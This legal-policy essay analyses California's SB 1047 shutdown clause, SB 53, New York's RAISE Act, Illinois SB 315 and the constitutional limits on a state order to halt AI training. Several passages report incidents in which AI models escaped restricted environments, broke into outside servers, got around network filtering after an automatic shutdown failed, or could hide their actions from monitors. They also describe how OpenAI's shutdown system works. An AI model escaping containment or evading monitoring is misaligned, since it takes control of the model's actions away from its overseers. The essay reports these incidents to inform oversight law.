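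In the June version, the attorney general could ask a court for a restraining order, an injunction, deletion of the model or a full shutdown. According to the committee's analysis, these remedies were available only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described a version under which a court could order a developer to modify a model, shut it down fully or delete it.

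The final text provides for "injunctive or declaratory relief" and any other relief the court considers appropriate, but does not mention shutdown or deletion among the remedies. A developer resisting a halt would have argued that the legislature had deliberately removed court-ordered shutdowns from the bill. The attorney general would have replied that the general words cover every kind of injunction, so the bill did not need to list examples. The attorney general would probably have had the better argument, because courts ordinarily use injunctions to stop unlawful conduct.

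The final text was broader than the June version in one respect. It required harm or an imminent threat for the largest penalties but not for an injunction. Mowshowitz likewise wrote that, without harm, a failure to take reasonable care could lead only to injunctive relief. The attorney general could therefore have acted on a violation before anyone was hurt.

The bill required developers to follow their protocols as written. If a developer's protocol called for a full shutdown when a model escaped its test environment, and the developer kept training after an escape, the attorney general could have asked a judge to enforce the protocol. The attorney general would also have had a strong case against a developer that began training with no shutdown capability, although a judge might have lifted any order as soon as the developer installed one.

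A developer that followed a weak protocol would have been harder to stop, because the attorney general would have had to prove that the developer had failed to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been nearly as hard as proving a future nuisance, though the bill helped by listing evidence for the court to consider, including whether the protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. Because the bill specifically authorised injunctions, the attorney general could also have invoked the presumption from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

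The June version would also have given a governor some help by creating a Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on which AI safety events would probably amount to a state of emergency. The legislature dropped the division before passing the bill.

### What a violation would have cost

The largest penalties were capped at a share of the market price of the computing power used to train the model: 10 per cent for a first violation and 30 per cent for a later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only to violations from January 2026 onwards that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety.

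The maximum penalty for a first violation, $10 million, was small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. It equals about two days of computing on a cluster that costs $4.8 million a day. A developer racing a competitor might have been willing to pay it. An injunction would have been harder to treat as a business expense, because a judge can jail people who disobey one.

The formula would also have worked badly for a training run in progress. If a developer had used only $10 million of computing when the violation occurred, 10 per cent of the amount "used" would have been $1 million. The developer could also have argued that it owed nothing under the formula, since a model that had not passed 10^26 operations was not yet a covered model. A legislature that wanted to punish developers for defying a stop order could avoid both problems by setting a penalty for each day of continued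 training.

### The dispute over open models

Some of the fiercest opposition to the shutdown clause came from people who work on open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify a copy, and the developers cannot switch those copies off. Critics feared that the bill would either make open release illegal or force developers to build a remote kill switch into every model.

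The early wording gave them some reason to worry. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody of the developer or of a computing-cluster operator. If a start-up had downloaded an open model, modified it and run it on rented cloud servers, its copy might have fallen within that definition even though the original developer had no connection with those servers. The bill made an exception for some models released under standard licences, but the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) objected that the exception was too hard to interpret and too narrow.

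In June the committee replaced the definition. The new one let a developer build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, without altering the model itself, and excluded derivatives beyond the developer's control. The committee assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch". The final text went a little further and applied the same limit to the original model, so the shutdown covered only what the developer controlled.

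The same amendment made the clause much more relevant to training. The earlier definition referred to the "operation" of a model without mentioning training, which the June text listed first.

Even after these changes, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in *Fortune* in August 2024 that a kill switch would make programmers reluctant to build on open models. The amended bill already addressed most of that criticism, but open-weight developers had another serious concern in their duty to take reasonable care over derivatives. A developer could lose control of a model by publishing it and still be sued over the effects of someone else's modest fine-tuning. That risk might have discouraged open release even without a shutdown clause.

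The narrower definition also had a drawback for safety. After a developer publishes a model's parameters, a full shutdown stops only the developer's own copies. The developer can fully stop an open-weight model only before release, so the power to stop training matters more for open models than for closed ones.

### The votes and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and trade associations including CalChamber and TechNet opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes in July, received some of them, and concluded in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

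The California Senate first passed the bill 32–1. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate gave final approval 30–9 on August 29. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The final Senate vote met that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate and to the evidence behind it. He did not mention the shutdown requirement or argue that AI safety was a federal matter. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

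Newsom's main complaint was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was right about this gap, since a biology model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations could help someone design a pathogen. But a legislature can regulate large models first and add small ones later, and the bill's yearly review of the threshold would have helped. Newsom evidently came to accept a size threshold for a law with lighter duties, because a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

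He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, applying strict standards to a large system's most basic functions whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This was a fair description of the bill and a reasonable objection to regulating ordinary uses, but it is much weaker against controls on training, because a model can cause trouble before anyone outside the company uses it. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around its internet restrictions while performing what seems a fairly basic function, trying to answer a research question.

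Newsom's demand for empirical evidence was his most persuasive point in 2024. The committee had noted that the most advanced models then used only about a tenth of the computing power that would have brought them under the bill, and it thought it possible but unlikely that one of them could cause a critical harm. The legislature was therefore regulating models that did not yet exist. Yet Newsom agreed in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a rule that takes effect before a catastrophe has to rely partly on prediction. The Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of 2026 now supply some of the evidence he found missing.

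Newsom also argued that regulation had to keep pace with the technology. Parts of SB 1047 would have become outdated, particularly the fixed cost threshold. The shutdown duty was more adaptable because it required a result and let developers decide how to achieve it. Newsom pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was writing, but the bill already required developers to consider that guidance.

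Lastly, he feared that the bill would hold back innovation. CalChamber (2024) agreed, thanking him for stopping a bill that it believed would have threatened California's position as the centre of the industry. This fear is hard to test because the law never took effect. The risk of being sued over a model's later misuse could plausibly have changed what companies released. The shutdown requirement alone is less likely to have driven them away, as OpenAI has since built a similar capability without a law requiring it.

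Senator Wiener responded that the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. In a statement from his office, he called the large labs' safety commitments admirable but argued that voluntary promises are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

### How OpenAI stops its own training

OpenAI's safety policy contains a promise much like the one SB 1047 would have required. As Fortune (2026) reported after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says it will halt development of a model that reaches its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The policy is voluntary, but under SB 1047, a similar promise in a safety protocol would have given the attorney general grounds to ask for an injunction.

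Developers have also paused some training without being ordered to. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. Anthropic then became the second leading laboratory to reveal that it had paused some advanced training, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

OpenAI's next incident showed why a shutdown capability needs testing. On September 20, a model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

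Whether that would have violated SB 1047 depends on the meaning of "promptly". OpenAI could have argued that it had a manual shutdown and used it. The attorney general could have answered that a shutdown system that fails when needed hardly counts as a capability. A legislature could avoid this dispute by setting a maximum shutdown time and requiring regular drills.

OpenAI suspended training and evaluating its most capable models, as well as running them with tools. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that before restarting on October 1, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists containing models in isolated environments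 as its safeguard during research.

The company has also built a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. When monitoring software flags a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the system checks its permission and refuses the request if the job no longer has it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), attributes the delay to stored permissions that take a short time to expire. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests for model output until service returns.

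This is far quicker than the manual stop in September. If the system had worked that day as described, OpenAI could have cut off the model about 19 minutes after the incident began, assuming someone decided to intervene as soon as they acknowledged the alarm. Noticing the problem would have taken most of that time. A faster switch helps little if a developer is slow to detect a problem or reluctant to act on it.

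Control Room may also fall short of the full shutdown in SB 1047. It refuses requests for model output, which should quickly stall reinforcement learning. But in the first stage of training, the model learns from existing text, and the job doesn't have to request output in the same way. OpenAI can presumably stop those jobs by other means, but SB 1047 would have required it to be able to shut down training at every stage.

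In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal safeguards, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reported that they had not verified the repairs. SB 1047's annual audit would have given an outsider a regular opportunity to check.

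OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. SB 1047 would have left that decision to the company unless a court intervened, because the bill required the company's protocol to state when a full shutdown would begin but not what had to happen before training could restart.

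## The laws states enacted instead: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315

On September 29, 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law by the same senator. New York and Illinois then adopted much of its wording. All three laws require developers to describe their safety practices and report certain incidents, and let the attorney general sue for a fine when a large developer fails to do so. A state that learned of a dangerous training run through these disclosures would need another law to stop it.

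### Who has to report what

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, counting affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The enacted texts, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly, set these terms:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
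|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish online, review yearly, publish changes within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Transparency report (all frontier developers) | By the release of each new model | Same | Same |
| Summary of risks from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, to the Office of Emergency Services | Same, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Same, to the state emergency management agency |
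| Critical safety incident (all frontier developers) | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Outside audit (large developers) | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
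| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Smaller frontier developers have duties under these acts but face none of the fines in the table. A start-up with billions in investment and no product yet could train a model above 10^26 operations, fail to report a serious incident and owe no fine under SB 53. California's attorney general might still sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats breaking another law as an unlawful business practice, but the usual penalty is at most $2,500 per violation.

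### What California kept from SB 1047

After vetoing SB 1047, which he said lacked evidence, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticised the bill's shutdown clause, led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025.

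The group wanted developers to disclose what they know about their own models. It pointed to the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes cancer, and argued that policymakers need such information to write good rules. It also favoured mandatory incident reports from developers, voluntary reports from users, outside assessments, and protection for employees who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says SB 53 adopts key elements of the report.

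The legislature left the outside assessments out of SB 53. An earlier version required annual audits from 2030, a date the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature had removed the audits by September 2025, and the committee's analysis of the near-final bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists their removal among several concessions to opponents. The legislature had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

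SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, and it puts no duties on companies that rent out computing clusters. The only cluster it mentions is CalCompute, a proposed public facility for researchers, which was also in SB 1047. It also drops SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the size threshold by regulation, whereas under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

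The experts' report warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and possibly dangerous models. CalChamber and two other trade groups quoted this warning in arguing against the bill's $500 million revenue test. They were right that the test leaves a gap, although smaller companies must still report incidents once they pass the computing threshold.

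Anthropic supported SB 53. It contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and argued that without a law, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety programmes. CalChamber and its allies thought a $1 million fine was too high for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. Even the fine would then have been irrelevant to a 29-day training run, which would finish before the correction period ended.

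### Risks inside the laboratory

SB 53 emphasizes published documents, but it also addresses how large developers use their own models internally. A developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state its summaries of these risks, normally every three months. The expert group had argued for attention to internal use because a sufficiently capable system might learn to deceive the people supervising it.

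These summaries could alert the state to a dangerous model before its release, but they are three months apart, so a developer could start and finish a 29-day run between two of them. The act also refers to "internal use" without saying whether training counts. A reinforcement learning run in which agents write and execute code looks a lot like use, much more so than a run that only predicts existing text.

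Incident reports should arrive sooner, but the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model or theft of its parameters counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once it has happened. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

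In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently without physically injuring anyone. If no one was injured, whether SB 53 required a report under this definition probably depends on whether exploiting a software flaw is a "deceptive technique". The same question arises for the research model that found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering in September. Legislators who want such events reported should require a report whenever a model escapes a restricted environment, whether or not anyone is hurt.

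SB 53 accommodates federal law in several ways. It does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard if that standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this option violates SB 53 if it breaks the federal standard.

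The federal standard need not require developers to send reports to California, so the state could lose its own warning of a dangerous run. New York allows the same substitution but requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if the standard also requires comparable outside audits.

### How New York's governor changed the RAISE Act

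The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher than the law that takes effect in January. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from acts by a model that would be crimes if a person committed them. The bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one, and it let the attorney general seek an injunction.

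The ban did not cover training, but it did cover some internal use, because "deploy" included using a model as well as giving it to others. A developer that used a dangerous unreleased model in its finance department would have been deploying it. Under the current law, a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party.

The June bill also defined an incident more broadly. It included the critical failure of a technical control, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would very probably have qualified under that definition, but it might not under the current text, which copies California's.

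The earlier bill was weaker in one respect. It applied only to a company that had already trained a frontier model, so a newcomer could have finished its first training run before it had any duties. The current law covers a developer that has begun training and intends to pass the threshold.

Governor Kathy Hochul asked for the changes. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to amend it in the next session. According to Davis Polk, Hochul approved the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

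Hochul had a point, because the bill required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and avoid "unreasonable risk", and a company facing a $30 million penalty would want to know what those terms meant. But courts apply reasonableness standards in ordinary negligence cases, and the legislature could have defined the terms or let an agency define them instead of deleting the ban.

New York did gain a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the act, write rules, and fund itself by charging large developers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that developers will send their safety reports to the office instead of to the attorney general. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) finds that some provisions differ markedly from California's,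 even though the amendments brought the two laws closer.

The office can require more information than the act does, including information after an incident. It almost certainly could not use its rulemaking power to create a stop order, because its rules must implement the act and nothing in the act concerns stopping a model. New York's highest court strictly enforced this kind of limit in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down a statewide smoking rule because a health agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature.

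### Illinois and its auditors

When Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were captive to special interests, the Daily Herald reported. Illinois took most of the bill's text from the California and New York laws and added a yearly audit requirement, which Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls a first for a state AI law.

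The audits start in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have relevant expertise, neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Auditors can see whatever they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but the developer may make them read everything on its premises or forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

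This kind of audit checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework. If the framework is weak, an auditor could accurately report that a company training a very dangerous model has fully complied. The act also does not require auditors to tell anyone outside the company if they discover an imminent danger, and it gives the attorney general only the redacted report.

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), who studies AI law, doubts that this is specific enough to produce a working system. The act gives no state agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. Since developers choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible.

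Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies and set standards for them. Illinois has no such body for AI, but Virginia has ordered a study of licensed AI auditors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

Bullock calls the audit provisions well designed. He blames Illinois's lack of capacity to run a complex technical programme for companies based in other states. He may be right, but a few additions would help without adding much burden. The legislature could let the emergency agency set minimum qualifications and disqualify bad auditors, give the attorney general the full report, and require an auditor to report an imminent danger within 24 hours.

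### If a report revealed a dangerous run

Suppose that on January 4, 2027, with all three laws in force, a large developer starts a training run and finds the model deceiving its monitors in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. The developer would have to tell New York and Illinois by January 7 and California by January 19. If the cluster needs 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the run would be about a tenth finished on January 7 and about half finished on January 19. A cluster ten times larger would reach 10^26 operations before either deadline.

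The developer might also argue that it had nothing to report, because the duty covers only a "frontier model", which the definition says "was trained" above the threshold, and its run is still below 10^26 operations. The argument fails if the developer is further training a model that has already passed the threshold. A judge might reject it anyway, because the acts plainly cover developers who are still training. A legislature could settle this by adding "or is being trained" to the definition.

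An employee could warn the state sooner. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. California's legislature removed contractors from this protection, so it doesn't cover an outside tester who finds the same danger. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

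After receiving an incident report, the state could send it to officials with more power. California and Illinois may pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. New York's office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. None of the acts expressly lets an official inspect a data centre or demand the model's test results, so the attorney general would have to issue an ordinary investigative subpoena and wait for a response.

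A developer that reported the incident on time, told the truth and followed its framework would owe no fine, however dangerous the run. If it concealed the incident, California could seek up to $1 million, about the cost of five hours of computing on a cluster that costs $4.8 million a day. The developer would not have to stop the run in either case.

The report would be most useful as evidence. A governor could rely on it when proclaiming an emergency, and an attorney general could attach it to an application for a restraining order. The acts exempt incident reports from public-records requests but do not bar the state from using them in court. A developer also could not claim that complying with SB 53 protects it from a nuisance suit.

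The filing requirement in New York and Illinois applies to training itself. New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against a business that persistently breaks the law. A developer that trained in New York for weeks without filing could face a court order to stop, even though the RAISE Act's daily fine is small. The developer could end the case by filing the short statement and paying its share of the costs, so the state could not use this rule to keep a dangerous run shut down.

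### When a developer promises to pause

A published promise to pause training can become a legal duty. All three acts require large developers to comply with their own frameworks and allow penalties if they don't. If OpenAI includes its promise to halt development at the highest risk level in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California can enforce that promise. Illinois could do the same from 2028.

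None of the acts requires a developer to make such a promise. The framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally, but it need not identify a point at which training stops.

The penalty for breaking a promise to pause would depend on how a court counted violations, and the acts do not specify whether each day is a separate one. For a developer that trained for 20 days past the point where it had promised to stop, the maximum would be $1 million in either California or New York if the 20 days counted as one violation. If each day counted separately, the maximum would be $20 million in California and $58 million in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that a state might be able to penalise several violations in a single day.

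An injunction is harder to predict. California's attorney general could seek one under the Unfair Competition Law, and New York's could again use the Executive Law. The developer in New York would have a good counterargument, because the legislature removed an injunction clause from the RAISE Act in 2026. The attorney general could cite the sentence preserving existing remedies and argue that removing one clause did not repeal another statute.

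A developer can also change its promise, but it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this rule would let a company drop its commitment to pause on the first day of a 29-day training run and tell the public after the run had finished. The attorney general would argue that the published version remains binding until the company replaces it. That seems the better reading, because the acts are meant to keep the public informed. The legislature could remove the doubt by making changes take effect only when published.

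A company's promise to pause would be easiest to enforce if the trigger were something an outsider can check, such as a model's escape from a restricted environment. A promise to pause when a model becomes "critically dangerous" leaves most of the decision to the company, and a judge would hesitate to overrule the company's engineers on a technical assessment.

### Enforcement so far

Only California's law has taken effect, so only it can have an enforcement record. One public accusation shows how hard it may be to enforce a framework. *Fortune* reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI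 had not put them in place.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not believe this model had that ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

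The dispute concerned a release, but a promise to pause training could cause the same problem, because the developer writes the promise, rates its own model and then interprets the promise when someone complains. A court might read ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, but no court has yet decided how to read a framework under SB 53.

California sued OpenAI in November under public nuisance and unfair competition law, under which a court can issue an injunction, whereas SB 53's penalty clause allows only monetary penalties.

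SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services must publish only anonymised totals, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027. The attorney general's first annual report on whistleblowers will also be anonymised. Readers will be able to see whether developers reported incidents, but probably not which companies did or whether the state responded.

### Thin documents and the case for a light law

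A company can satisfy SB 53 with a document that contains little detail. Bullock's example is xAI, whose published framework describes its safety practices briefly and in general terms, although Elon Musk has often warned that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. Bullock thinks the framework complies with the law, and sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match its competitors' level of detail.

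The law may even encourage vague commitments, because a developer can be penalized for breaking a promise to pause training under clear conditions but would be hard to penalize if it had promised only to "consider appropriate measures." Customers, investors and employees may still expect more than the legal minimum, and many companies published detailed frameworks before any law required them to. That pressure would probably have the least effect on a company that had decided to take more risks than its rivals.

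New York is better placed to demand detail than California or Illinois. Its act requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while the other two states ask only how the developer "approaches" it. New York's new office could build on that wording in its rules. Bullock, however, doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as a federal department could, and mentions both constitutional and practical limits.

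Bullock nevertheless approves of SB 53's light touch. Supporters regard the law as a critical first step, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states while there is no comprehensive federal framework. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that further laws might be necessary as smaller developers become able to build dangerous models.

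The best argument for starting this way is that a legislature needs evidence before it gives an official the power to stop a training run. Incident reports could show how often models escape control and how quickly developers respond. Comparing frameworks could show which companies already have workable conditions for a pause. Newsom found this kind of evidence lacking in 2024, and a judge reviewing a stop order would want it too.

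The narrow definition of an incident weakens that argument considerably. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report any of the more than 80 losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit if none of them injured anyone or involved the kind of deception the law covers. The state's first annual total of reported incidents could then correctly be zero.

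## Writing a state halt that survives the Constitution when Congress is silent

Since none of the three state acts lets an official stop a training run, a legislature that wants this power has to write it. The example statute does so in four clauses:

1. The attorney general may order a developer to halt a training run that has passed 10^26 operations, or that the developer intends to take past that number.
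2. The order covers only computing equipment at sites in the state.
3. The attorney general must first find in writing that continuing the run poses an imminent catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines that risk.
4. A developer that keeps training owes $10 million a day.

No court has reviewed a law like this. The predictions below are based on cases about other industries and assume that Congress has not legislated on frontier training.

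### Discrimination and effects on other states

Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts almost always strike down a state law that favours local businesses over out-of-state competitors. The example statute treats every developer with chips in the state alike, and would remain neutral even if all of them had their headquarters in other states. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil producers running petrol stations in Maryland, although the state had no oil producers of its own. A developer could still win by proving a protectionist motive, for example with statements from legislators that the law would help a local AI company catch up.

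The developer would next argue that halting a run in one state controls commerce in all the others. This argument was stronger before 2023. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court wrote that a state may not control commerce wholly outside its borders, and some lower courts treated this as an almost automatic bar.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) removed most of that bar. California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. The state imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. Two farm groups sued, alleging that compliance would raise production costs by 9.2 per cent, or more than $13 a pig.

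All nine justices refused to strike down the law merely because of its practical effects on farms in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that many, perhaps most, state laws have such effects in a national market. He read the older cases as involving states that deliberately discriminated against outsiders, often by tying local prices to prices elsewhere. The example statute sets no prices and directly controls only equipment in the state, so it should pass this test.

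### Weighing the burden against the benefit

Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a neutral law is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. The case, like a stop order, involved an official's command to a single company. Arizona had forbidden a grower to send uncrated cantaloupes to the grower's packing plant in California, about 30 miles away, and complying would have required a new plant costing about $200,000. Arizona mainly wanted the melons labeled as grown in the state, and the Supreme Court ruled for the grower.

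In *Ross*, the justices disagreed about whether judges could do this balancing in the pork case and whether the farm groups had alleged a substantial burden:

| Justices | Could judges balance here? | Substantial burden alleged? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Uphold the dismissal |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Uphold the dismissal |
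| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the farm groups try again |

California therefore won 5–4, but six justices preserved the balancing test. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, says the Court as a whole found the burden too small, but only four justices held that view. Goldsmith and Volokh, in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, count four and expect lower courts to treat those four justices' view as controlling because it is the narrowest ground for the result.

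Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion should worry a state that wants to halt training. She thought that the burden on farmers was substantial but that judges could not weigh it against a moral objection to cruelty. Lives saved may be easier to weigh against money, since safety regulators do this routinely. If Barrett agreed, she and the four dissenters would form a majority willing to weigh a halt's burden against its benefits, although the developer would still have to show that the burden was clearly excessive.

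A halt would burden other states more than an ordinary compliance cost does, because their residents would get the model late or not at all. Arnold & Porter thinks the best remaining *Pike* claims involve laws that companies cannot avoid by leaving a state's market or separating their production, costs they cannot pass on to customers, and burdens that fall most heavily on consumers elsewhere. The example statute does fairly well by these criteria, because a developer can avoid it by training in another state, and local customers lose the model along with everyone else. But the developer cannot separate its production by state.

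On the other side of the scale, the state would claim to prevent mass death. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the *Pike* Court specifically noted it was not dealing with safety legislation. But calling a law a safety measure isn't enough. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double trailers after evidence showed that they were about as safe as the shorter trucks Iowa allowed.

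A developer might also cite *Kassel* because courts have been especially protective of trucks, trains and other means of moving goods between states. Goldsmith and Volokh distinguish digital content from the physical infrastructure of the internet, and a data centre is arguably infrastructure. But a cluster on a training run makes a product rather than carrying other people's traffic, so it seems closer to a factory. The state would probably win the balancing test if it had good evidence about the particular run.

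### Reaching training in another state

If the legislature deleted the second clause, California's attorney general could halt training anywhere by a company that sells models in California. An order that reached OpenAI's chips in Abilene, Texas, would be much harder to defend. Arnold & Porter thinks states are on relatively firm legal ground when they regulate AI developed within their borders, but sees a possible constitutional violation if North Dakota regulated development elsewhere because of a general interest in safe AI.

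*Ross* does not settle the matter, because California regulated only pork sold in the state. The Court left open whether other constitutional principles stop one state from directly controlling conduct in another. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh named three other clauses that might limit such laws, including the one requiring states to respect each other's laws and judgments.

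Lower courts still enforce some territorial limits. After *Ross*, a federal appeals court blocked Minnesota from controlling the price of drugs that manufacturers sold to wholesalers outside the state. In 2015 another appeals court struck down California's royalty on art sales in other states whose only link to California was the seller's residence. A San Francisco headquarters might likewise be too weak a link for California to halt training in Texas.

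California's best answer would be that the danger crosses state lines. If a model in Texas were attacking hospitals in Los Angeles, the attorney general could point to specific injuries to Californians. The argument weakens if the finding describes a risk to humanity in general, since every state could then claim to govern every training run. The result is uncertain even with strong evidence of local harm.

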